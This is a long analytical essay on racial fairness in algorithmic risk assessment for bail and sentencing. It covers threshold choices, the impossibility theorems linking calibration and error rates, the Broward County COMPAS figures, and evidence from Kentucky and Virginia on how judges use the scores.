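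Using separate risk thresholds for Black and white defendants can raise the expected number of reoffenders without reducing the number of people jailed. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, imagines a tool that classes white defendants as high-risk from 15 percent and Black defendants only from 25 percent. If the court jails everyone in the high-risk class, a Black defendant at 24 percent goes free while a white defendant at 16 percent stays in jail. Jailing the Black defendant instead of the white one would keep the jail population the same and lower the expected number of reoffenders by 0.08. Such swaps remain possible until the two thresholds are equal.

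In the example of groups A and B, suppose the court jails everyone it flags, 750 people in all. To equalize the false positive rates without jailing more people, it would have to release 105 people at 60 percent risk from group A and jail 105 people at 20 percent risk from group B. Both rates would then be 26 percent. The number of released people who reoffend would rise from 250 to about 292, and the number of people jailed needlessly would rise from 300 to about 342.

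Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data on real defendants in Broward County to estimate how much equalizing false positive rates would reduce public safety, and concluded that the reduction can be large. According to Mayson, equalizing the rates there without detaining more people would have raised violent crime by 7 percent. The data cover only defendants the county had scored, and count arrests, so this presumably means 7 percent more arrests for violent crime among those defendants, not across the county. Mayson adds that the additional crime may mainly harm Black communities, because most crime is between people of the same race.

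The same conflict occurs in medicine. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimated diabetes risk from survey data on 18,000 people and assumed that screening benefits anyone whose risk is above 1.5 percent. Among patients with diabetes, screening at that threshold would miss 1.7 percent of white patients and less than 0.1 percent of Asian patients. Thresholds of 0.9 percent for white patients and 2.5 percent for Asian patients would make both rates 0.7 percent. But doctors would then screen white patients who were unlikely to benefit and skip Asian patients who probably would.

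The comparison with jail is imperfect because a high-risk defendant benefits from being released, while a patient whom the doctor wrongly skips is harmed. Equalizing error rates in court therefore shifts the burden from some defendants to others and to victims, which someone who thinks courts jail too many people may accept.

A single threshold also treats people with equal risk alike only if the tool estimates their risk well. Mayson recalls that in New Orleans, three past arrests were a bad sign in a white man but meant little in a Black man, because police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things. A tool that ignores race would give both men the same score. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found this kind of error in their diabetes model. Without race or ethnicity as an input, it put one hypothetical Asian patient's risk at 1.15 percent, when close to 2 percent of similar patients had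 diabetes. Defenders of a single threshold may therefore have to let the tool use race, which many lawyers regard as unconstitutional.

Single thresholds also require the right label, meaning the outcome the tool is trained to predict. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), a review by Corbett-Davies and Goel that argues for single thresholds, calls label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning" (quoted in Mayson). If the tool predicts arrests and arrests exaggerate one group's offending, a single threshold for arrest risk flags members of that group at a lower risk of actual offending than other people.

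Mayson also objects to equal error rates because they compare people by what they go on to do, which nobody knows at the hearing, and calls it "nonsensical" to base a forecast on that. This seems too strong, since doctors judge a test by its false positive rate without knowing in advance who is healthy, and a court can evaluate a risk score the same way. The objection is more convincing against making equal error rates the rule for deciding individual cases.

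### Where the difference in rates comes from

The arithmetic is the same whatever produced the measured base rates. If police over-arrest one group, as they seem to for drugs but not for violence, that group's measured rate rises, and its false positive rate usually rises too. The base-rate explanation is therefore compatible with biased arrests. It links the difference in errors to the difference in measured rates, but doesn't explain why the measured rates differ.

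Even a real difference in offending may have causes outside the people the tool scores. Skeem and Lowenkamp attribute valid differences in risk to circumstances such as poverty, neighbourhood and education, which reflect long-standing inequality in the United States. Mayson largely agrees, and stresses that a difference in crime rates is not evidence of a difference in innate propensity. The difference in offending also depends on the type of crime. White men hold most of the senior jobs in finance, and Mayson infers from this that they commit a disproportionate share of high-stakes financial crime. A tool that predicted such crimes would presumably reverse the usual racial disparity.

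Earlier punishment may be another cause. Mayson cites research on misdemeanour cases, which found that defendants detained before trial were more likely to face new charges within 18 months because of the detention. New York judges released Black defendants less often than white defendants. If detention has the same effect there, it has raised Black defendants' later reoffending. A tool would then correctly score them as riskier, and some judges would jail them again because of those scores.

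### Whether an accurate forecast justifies detention

The tool scored the 200 people whom the court wrongly flagged in group A no more harshly than people in group B with the same risk, but they can still object to being jailed over a 60 percent chance of reoffending. Group A has more people in that position because its base rate is higher. Justifying their detention also requires a judgment about how likely a crime must be before the state may jail someone to prevent it, and data on reoffending cannot settle that.

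In Skeem and Lowenkamp's results, 21 percent of people in the highest PCRA class had a new violent arrest. A post on the Marquette University Law School blog notes that this is far below proof beyond reasonable doubt, which the state needs to convict someone. The post asks whether it is enough to lengthen the sentence of someone already convicted, or at least to justify longer supervision.

Skeem and Lowenkamp think a sentencing court should first decide what range of punishment the crime deserves, say five to nine years, and use risk only to choose within it. A high-risk offender might get eight years, but never more than nine. Lowenkamp nevertheless advises against using the PCRA for sentencing without further research. Their approach does not carry over to bail, because no court has yet convicted the defendant of the charge and there is no deserved punishment to set a limit.

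Some critics would go further and say that the state has no right to detain people because of a risk that its own past injustices helped create. Mayson mentions this argument without endorsing it. But a released defendant's victims often come from the same disadvantaged community and are no more responsible for its history. A court that disregards risk because of its origins may therefore be less fair to those victims, even if it is fairer to the defendant.

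### Whether prediction must repeat past inequality

Mayson compares all prediction to a mirror because forecasters assume that the future will resemble the past unless someone intervenes. If an event has happened more often to Black people, any competent forecaster will predict it more often for them, whichever inputs they use. A judge who relies on intuition and a list of earlier arrests projects the same inequality forward, but less precisely and without a formula that others can inspect. Mayson therefore doubts that replacing algorithms with judges' own predictions would help.

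The mirror metaphor fits real differences in offending well but fits errors in the data poorly, because those errors do not always skew predictions in the same direction. Selective release and unsolved assaults, for example, can make some people look safer than they are. Designers can also correct some distortions, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did in New York. Mayson accepts that distortions can sometimes be corrected, and would have courts stop predicting any outcome they cannot measure without racial distortion.

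Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also reject the idea that models only reproduce past bias. They argue that models amplify it, but their evidence, discussed earlier, comes from a model trained to imitate COMPAS.

Individual risk can also change over time. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite a study in which 47 percent of people in the highest PCRA class had moved to a lower one when officers reassessed them about nine months later. In the same study, unemployment among high-risk people fell from 79 to 49 percent between assessments. Some of this change would probably have happened anyway, since people assessed at a low point in their lives tend to recover somewhat. Skeem and Lowenkamp say it is still unclear whether deliberately changing such factors would reduce reoffending.

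Mayson thinks that courts should normally respond to high risk with support, and reserve detention for the few people who pose an acute threat. False positives would then do much less harm, because people wrongly flagged by the tool would get help rather than be detained. One objection is that crime, like risk, has social causes, so the same reasoning would rule out punishment. Mayson replies that punishment also expresses blame for a past act, while a risk score is only a forecast, and the sensible response to a forecast is whatever reduces the harm with the fewest drawbacks. Another objection is that support may not work. Mayson concedes that there is little evidence about which measures reduce an individual's risk, but says the same is true of electronic monitoring.

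Support would still have to go to some people and not others. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider giving defendants vouchers for a ride to court, since many people miss hearings because they lack transport and then go to jail. In Boston, Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. A programme that tried to get as many people as possible to court would therefore spend more of its money on white defendants. Offering rides to equal shares of both groups would get fewer people to court on the same budget.

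## Why a calibrated score cannot also have equal error rates

When two groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool cannot have the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate and equally reliable flags in both. ProPublica compared error rates, while Northpointe compared the reliability of flags. On this account, their definitions of fairness were incompatible, and no redesign of COMPAS could have satisfied both. The mathematics is settled, but it does not determine which definition should matter to a court.

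The conflict is much older than COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces it to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

### Deriving the conflict from a table of counts

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict follows from the four counts that describe any yes-or-no prediction. Suppose a group has N people and a base rate of p, so pN of them reoffend and (1 − p)N do not. If FNR is the false negative rate, the number of reoffenders whom the tool correctly flags (the true positives) is

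TP = pN × (1 − FNR).

Let PPV, short for positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend. If PPV is 60 percent, there are 40 false positives for every 60 true positives. In general, the number of false positives is

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The false positive rate, FPR, is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. Substituting the first equation into the second and dividing gives

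FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

This identity follows from the definitions alone, so it applies to a judge's guesses as much as to a formula. If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups and p differs, the false positive rates must differ. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Base rate of 50 percent | Base rate of 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
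| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| Of these, flagged | 200 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 40 percent | 27 percent |

The first group has more correct flags, so at the same PPV it must also have more wrong ones. It also has fewer people who do not reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

Closing this gap makes another quantity differ between the groups. A designer could equalize the false positive rates by having the tool miss more reoffenders in the first group, or equalize both error rates and accept that flags will be less reliable in one group than in the other. For example, if the tool flagged 240 of the 600 people in the second group who do not reoffend, both false positive rates would be 40 percent, but a flag would be right 50 percent of the time in the second group and 60 percent in the first.

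### The Broward County figures

The next table applies the identity to ProPublica's counts, as tabulated in *Algorithmic Fairness*, part of the online course Elements of Data Science. The last column shows the figure for Black defendants divided by the figure for white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1.06 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
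| 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.38 |
| FPR (the product) | 0.45 | 0.23 | 1.91 |

The difference in base rates is the largest factor in the gap between false positive rates. If Black defendants had kept their own base rate but had white defendants' PPV and FNR, their false positive rate would have been 38 percent, lower than the actual 45 percent but still far above white defendants' 23 percent. With Barenstein's corrected data, the base-rate ratio is larger, at about 1.8. This calculation divides up the gap arithmetically but cannot identify its causes, partly because moving the threshold changes both PPV and FNR.

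Chouldechova calculated that if a flag had to be equally reliable for Black and white defendants (equal PPV), equalizing only the false positive rates, at white defendants' level, would mean missing about 70 percent of the Black defendants who were rearrested. COMPAS missed 28 percent. Chouldechova suggests that, at least in some cases, it may be better to let PPV differ.

The course estimates that giving each group the error rates of all defendants combined would require a threshold of about 3.2 for white defendants and 5.1 for Black defendants. (These are interpolations, since COMPAS scores are whole numbers.) Among flagged defendants, 55 percent of white and 66 percent of Black defendants would then be rearrested, a gap of 11 points instead of the original four. The gap would also widen among defendants with low scores, with 27 percent of white and 38 percent of Black defendants rearrested.

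### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 30 percent, 30 percent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in each group.
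- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.

The balance conditions are versions of equal error rates for scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

The proof needs only a little algebra. If a group's scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people who reoffend, so the group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend, and y the average score of people who do. Then

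(1 − p)x + py = p.

With a base rate of 50 percent, this simplifies to x + y = 1. With a base rate of 40 percent, it simplifies to 1.5x + y = 1. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, and the only values that satisfy both equations are x = 0 and y = 1. The score must then predict perfectly, giving 100 percent to everyone who reoffends and zero to everyone else. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have many solutions. One is to give everyone the base rate as their score, which satisfies all three conditions but does not help predict who will reoffend.

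Strictly speaking, a calibrated score can have equal error rates at a single threshold even when two groups have different base rates. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. In the first, half the people have a 60 percent risk and half have a 40 percent risk. In the second, 480 people have a 50 percent risk and the rest have a risk of about 31 percent. If each person's score equals their risk and the threshold is 45 percent, both groups have false positive and false negative rates of 40 percent, although their base rates are 50 and 40 percent. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out when such scores exist, according to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026).

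The conflict still applies to COMPAS. In the example, a flag means a 60 percent risk in one group and a 50 percent risk in the other, so predictive parity fails. The equal error rates also depend on the threshold. If the court lowers it to 35 percent, the false positive rate rises to 100 percent in the first group and stays at 40 percent in the second. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, only a perfect score can both mean the same thing in each group and have equal error rates at every threshold. They also show that a score with either property cannot have the same distribution in both groups unless it carries no information about who will reoffend.

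### How large the conflict is

A small difference in base rates causes only a small conflict. With the PPV of 0.6 and FNR of 0.4 used above, base rates of 42 and 40 percent would give false positive rates of 29 and 27 percent, which a court might reasonably treat as equal. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which all three conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem gives no practical figure for "nearly", so the size of the conflict has to be measured from the data, and in Broward County it was large.

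Greater accuracy also narrows the gap in false positive rates. Raising PPV to 0.9 and lowering FNR to 0.1 in both groups of the first example would reduce these rates from 40 and 27 percent to 10 and 7 percent. The first group's rate would still be one and a half times the second's, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged. At the moderate accuracy of current tools, the gap can be large at most thresholds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated a calibrated score for 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent, and found a gap in error rates across the whole range of thresholds.

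The theorems also treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* proves that a classification rule can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity when people decide whether to obey the law partly in response to the rule. Chouldechova's identity implies that an imperfect rule can do this only if people's responses make the base rates equal. That seems unlikely in bail decisions, where few defendants know how a tool works and its designers have little control over how often people offend.

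Matsui Smola and Smola conclude, more pessimistically, that passing a finite list of statistical tests can never certify a tool as fair. Whenever two groups' data differ, the tool would fail some further test, even if the base rates are equal. But they count any detectable difference between the groups as potentially unfair. Someone who thinks some differences are harmless can accept the theorem and still believe that a short list of tests covers what matters.

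### The case for equal error rates

In 2016 Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal error rates as a standard for yes-or-no predictions and called it equalized odds. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that Hardt and his coauthors did not require calibration, so they could look for the best-performing rule that equalized both error rates. The moral idea behind the standard is that people who behave the same way should be treated the same way. Kleinberg and colleagues write that if people who never reoffend get higher scores in one group than in another, those with the higher scores "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

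Unequal error rates can also lead to unequal punishment. Chouldechova imagines a court that gives low-risk offenders the minimum sentence and high-risk offenders the maximum. Among people who do not reoffend, the racial gap in average sentences is then the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the maximum were a year longer than the minimum, ProPublica's error rates would mean that Black defendants' sentences were on average 2.6 months longer than white defendants' among people who are not rearrested, and 2.4 months longer among those who are.

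Chouldechova also applied approximate Pennsylvania sentencing ranges to the Broward defendants. Under these ranges, Black defendants would have received longer average sentences for every class of charge except the most serious, which had too few cases for a clear result. This argument applies only where a high score leads to harsher treatment. If a high score led to extra help, the same error rates would give Black defendants more of it.

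Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration is the wrong kind of standard because it concerns what to believe, while fairness is mostly about what to do. In one of her examples, a baby is found in a house with a bat, and the doctor recommends rabies shots despite thinking infection very unlikely, because untreated rabies is fatal. The right action depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on the probability.

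The distinction is useful, but calibration still matters for decisions. If a score of 7 meant a 60 percent risk for one group and a 40 percent risk for another, a judge who detained everyone with a 7 would hold the groups to different standards. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a judge who knew this would have an incentive to treat defendants with the same score differently by race.

Hellman's own measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. Criminal law traditionally treats convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one, and she argues that courts should weigh the two errors the same way for every group. In ProPublica's data, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. COMPAS's errors therefore look as if needlessly flagging a Black defendant counted as less serious than failing to flag one who went on to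 reoffend.

Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading. Because of inframarginality, the ratio can differ between groups even if the court applies the same standard to everyone. She therefore treats an unequal ratio as a sign of possible unfairness, not proof of it. A court that finds one has reason to check the data for bias and to ask whether a real difference in base rates comes from an earlier injustice. For example, if people who were abused as children reoffend more often, a parole board that counts the abuse against them adds to the original wrong.

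### The case for calibration

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that talk of a trade-off between calibration and equal false positive rates assumes that both matter, and argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses a thought experiment to reject most of the other proposed criteria too. Each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the chance on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50 percent. Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

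| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, with chance of heads | 12 at 75 percent, 8 at 12.5 percent | 10 at 60 percent, 10 at 40 percent |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that are correct | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The algorithm seems perfectly fair because it uses the best possible evidence and ignores which room a person is in, yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, even though the base rates are equal. It satisfies only calibration within groups. The error rates differ because Room B has more coins with nearly even odds, whose flips are harder to predict. The algorithm also violates predictive parity, the measure that Northpointe emphasized, so Hedden's argument does not support that measure. It supports the stricter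 requirement that each score mean the same thing in each group. COMPAS roughly met that requirement. Among defendants with a score of 7, 60 percent of those who were white and 61 percent of those who were Black reoffended, according to figures quoted in Elements of Data Science.

A single case can show that a criterion is not always necessary for fairness, but not whether the criterion matters in court. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and affects people's lives in ways that change the inputs to a prediction. He also accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, which is close to Hellman's view.

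*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They argue that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. One clear difference between the cases is that a coin's label gives that coin's own chance, while a risk tool estimates a defendant's chance from other people's records. The tool may overlook something that sets the defendant apart, and may do so more often in one group than in another.

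Others question whether calibration is necessary. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring does not automatically count as unfair bias, and that algorithms should be held to the same standard. It concludes that designers should remain free in principle to correct unequal false positive rates afterwards. Calibration can also require a tool to use race, as in the diabetes example, which Hedden is inclined to accept. If unlabelled coins landed heads 10 percent of the time in one room and 30 percent in another, he would rather let the predictions depend on the room than give up calibration.

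Calibration is also not enough for fairness. Suppose half of a group has a 20 percent risk and half has a 60 percent risk. A careless designer could give everyone in the group a score of 40 percent, and the score would be calibrated. A court with a threshold of 35 percent would then jail them all. Goel warned in a talk abstract posted in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable". He prefers to treat people with similar risk alike, as a single threshold does.

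A score can be calibrated for one way of grouping people but not for another. Elements of Data Science reports that COMPAS has about the same error rates for men and women but substantially different predictive values, the reverse of the pattern for race. A woman with a high score may therefore be less risky than a man with the same score, even if the score is perfectly calibrated by race.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests matching the criterion to the decision, with equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. This doesn't settle which criterion to use for bail, because a judge uses a score much as the doctor does but may detain someone as a result. Calibration seems the better requirement for the score, provided the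 label is sound and the tool uses the available information well. Unequal error rates are a useful measure of who is harmed by mistakes, and a reason to look for the cause of the disparity.

### What the theorems do not explain

The impossibility theorems show why no imperfect tool could have passed both ProPublica's and Northpointe's tests in Broward County, but not why the base rates there differed or whether arrests were a sound measure of reoffending. Every term in Chouldechova's identity depends on the same label, which here is a new arrest. Chouldechova notes that in 2015 the police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes, so some of the people counted as false positives probably did reoffend.

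In Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova's scenario of hidden reoffending, the true error rates stay unequal even though the true base rates are equal. The theorems do not rule out a calibrated tool with equal error rates in that case, so the remaining gap could not be defended as mathematically unavoidable.

A tool can also be miscalibrated and have unequal error rates, as PATTERN's general score does for Black and white men. The theorems show that a tool must fail at least one of these tests when base rates differ between groups, but they don't justify failing both.

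### Evaluating one decision in isolation

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) accepts the theorems but argues that they seem like a dilemma only because researchers evaluate a single decision and take everything around it as given. The conflict is harmful when an oppressed group more often has the characteristic that counts against people, here a high risk of crime, and the state responds to that characteristic with punishment. A perfect tool would be calibrated and have no errors, so it would pass every test discussed here except equal shares of high scores. If Black defendants reoffend more often because of unequal social conditions, it would still send more of them to jail.

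Green proposes acting before and after the decision. Better access to education, welfare and affordable housing could reduce the difference in risk, and legislatures could repeal criminal laws originally used against minorities. Courts could also make a high score less harmful by detaining fewer people or, as Mayson recommends, by offering support. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and saw no increase in reoffending. Algorithms could also help, for instance by identifying old criminal records that the state can erase.

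This is a strong reply to anyone who concludes from the theorems that the only choice is between two flawed definitions. It is less useful to a judge who has to decide today whom to release, because social reforms may take years to equalize base rates, and until then the conflict remains for any imperfect score. The same conflict would arise in a support programme that used scores to allocate scarce places.

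Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, also doubts that it makes sense to judge an algorithm apart from the institution that uses it, because the algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes". ProPublica's 45 percent, for example, is a share of people with medium or high scores. How many of them went to jail because of those scores depends on what the judges did.

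## How courts and judges use the scores

Even if a tool gave the same advice for Black and white defendants, judges might follow it more often for one group than for the other. This could explain racial differences in who goes to jail and for how long. It cannot explain the unequal error rates that ProPublica found, because those rates compare scores with later arrests and leave out judges' decisions. The best evidence comes from Kentucky, where a reform that asked judges to be more lenient helped white defendants about twice as much as Black defendants.

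### From a score to a decision

After a threshold converts the score into a level, such as "moderate risk", a table or a law assigns a recommendation to that level. Courts that use the PSA usually write their own table, so two counties can recommend different conditions for people with identical scores. Albright (2025) stresses in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the same prediction can support many recommendations, and that choosing among them is a policy decision.

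From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky scored defendants with a checklist of 12 questions worth up to 24 points, which McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides?*. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and the lack of a verified local address added 2. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to pay bail. Those two levels covered 90 percent of cases, but judges had been granting such release in only 32 percent. A cutoff that matched their existing practice would have been 4 points instead of 14.

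Kentucky's generous cutoff also made the racial gap in the advice smaller than a stricter cutoff would have. An earlier draft of the paper, Albright (2024), has an analysis by race that the main text of the later version omits. If every judge had followed the advice, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get release without money bail, because a larger share of them were in the high-risk class. White defendants were 10 points more likely to be in the low-risk class, so a law that covered only that class would have produced a gap of about 10 points with the same scores.

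Virginia's legislature wanted to save prison beds by keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so the state's sentencing commission set the cutoff to select the 25 percent with the lowest scores, according to Stevenson and Doleac's working paper *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019).

Judges usually see much less than the full assessment. In Kentucky, a court officer phoned the judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail and gave the risk level, but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes, and could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk". Virginia judges get a cover sheet with a box that staff tick if the defendant qualifies for an alternative to jail or prison. The score is further back in the paperwork, and the judge cannot tell from it how likely the person is to reoffend.

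Many judges know little about what goes into the scores. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29 percent of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the tool they used, while 22 percent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. A judge may therefore read "high risk" as a comment on the defendant's character, even when a young age, such as 19, is the main reason for the label.

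### What judges would have done without the tool

Suppose a tool classes 100 defendants in each of two groups as low-risk and recommends releasing all of them. Judges release 90 people in group A and 80 in group B. The advice was the same for both groups, so the judges' overrides account for the whole 10-point gap. Whether introducing the tool caused the gap depends on how many of the same people the judges would have released without it. The table shows three possibilities.

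| Released without the tool | Group A | Group B | Gap without the tool | Gap with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges treated the groups alike | 70 | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| Judges already favoured group A | 75 | 65 | 10 | 10 |
| Judges strongly favoured group A | 80 | 60 | 20 | 10 |

The tool creates the disparity in the first row, doesn't change it in the second and halves it in the third. In all three rows, more people in group B go free than before. Researchers who look only at overrides cannot tell these cases apart.

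The gap can also arise when every judge treats the two groups alike. Suppose one judge follows the advice in 95 percent of cases and another in 70 percent. If 80 people from group A and 40 from group B appear before the first judge, and the rest appear before the second, the totals are again 90 and 80. Training each judge to treat defendants alike would not close this gap, but it would close if both judges followed the advice equally often.

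### Kentucky's 2011 reform

Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, was the first to study the effects of Kentucky's law. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share rose by four points, from 63 to 67 percent. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that more than half of the early gain had disappeared by 2016.

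Albright instead measured how often judges granted release without money bail, which she calls lenient bail, and found a larger effect. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to those for high-risk defendants, from a base of 31 percent. The two results are compatible because a defendant who has to post money may still pay and go home. Many of the people who benefited from the law would probably have got out anyway by paying bail. Those who cannot pay stay in jail. McKay describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 who could not raise $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

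The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. To separate the recommendation's effect from that of this requirement, Albright compared defendants who scored 13 with those who scored 14. Their risk was nearly the same, but only those who scored 13 got the recommendation. After the law, scoring 13 rather than 14 raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. Before the law, it raised the chance by 6.5 percentage points, partly because a score of 13 was labeled "moderate" and a score of 14 "high". The difference, 6.2 percentage points, is a first estimate of the recommendation's effect.

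Some judges may have ignored the risk levels before the law, which would inflate that estimate. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Lenient bail jumped by 7.9 percentage points there before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Since 16 percent of defendants with a risk score of 14 got lenient bail, this is an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

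Albright thinks the recommendation worked by protecting judges from blame. A judge's mistake is obvious when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with the legislature. A surprising result from Virginia is consistent with this. Average sentences fell after courts adopted the state's separate tool for sex offenders, even though the tool could only lengthen the sentences that the state's guidelines allowed. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have let judges be lenient with less fear of blame.

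### Who benefited in Kentucky

Before the law took effect, judges granted lenient bail to Black and white defendants at similar rates, about 30 and 31 percent. According to Albright's 2024 draft, the recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. This difference appeared among defendants with identical scores, and only at scores low enough to qualify for the recommendation. Across all cases after the reform, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely to get lenient bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, so about two thirds of the observed gap came from how judges used the recommendation.

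One possible reason is that judges interpret the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. The Intercept (2020) describes a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones.

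Albright's later analysis suggests this is at most a small part of the explanation. When she allowed the response to the reform to vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Most of it came from differences between judges, as in the example with two courts. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, under 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30 percent. A judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points weaker for each additional 10 points in the Black share of that judge's defendants. Stevenson had found the same pattern in release rates.

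Race may still contribute to this gap. Kentucky judges are elected, and Albright suggests that those in more racially mixed counties may expect the recommendation to protect them less from public anger. If so, a county's racial make-up affects decisions even when a judge treats all defendants there alike. Other explanations are possible. The relationship between racial make-up and judges' decisions stayed about as large when Albright accounted for judges' experience, local crime rates and contested elections, but it lost statistical significance once she also accounted for whether the county was rural.

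Another weakness of the study is that Albright had less than three months of comparable data from before the law, because the state changed its scoring formula in March 2011. Those months included few high-risk cases for comparison. Still, the before-and-after design makes this the clearest evidence that a tool's use can create a racial gap. The result also resembles the first row of the table above, because Black defendants got lenient bail more often than before, but the increase was larger for white defendants.

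### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced its nonviolent risk assessment statewide in July 2002. It covers people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who have no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool, but that it produced no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

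According to the 2019 working paper, people who scored just low enough for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Yet fewer than half of those with the recommendation avoided jail or prison. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, so the overall incarceration rate did not change. Judges also seemed to rely on the tool less over time.

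Judges used much of their discretion to favor young defendants. The tool gives younger people higher scores because they reoffend more, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for mercy. After courts adopted the tool, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white defendants, so leniency towards the young may offset some of the racial difference in scores.

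Judges' departures from the scores also differed by race. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports that in the tool's first two years, Black defendants received sentences 27 percent longer than other defendants with the same risk score. Accounting for the guidelines' recommended sentence reduces the difference to about 15 percent, and comparing only people before the same judge reduces it to about 12 percent. The difference in Virginia therefore arises mostly within courtrooms, unlike in Kentucky, where it arose mostly between them.

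Virginia judges were already giving Black defendants harsher sentences, so these figures do not measure the tool's effect. Stevenson and Doleac compared changes in the racial gap among people eligible for the tool with changes among people who were not. They found no evidence that the gap widened statewide. Using six years of data, they estimated that Black defendants' sentences became 6 percent longer relative to white defendants'. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 percent shorter to 15 percent longer, which rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

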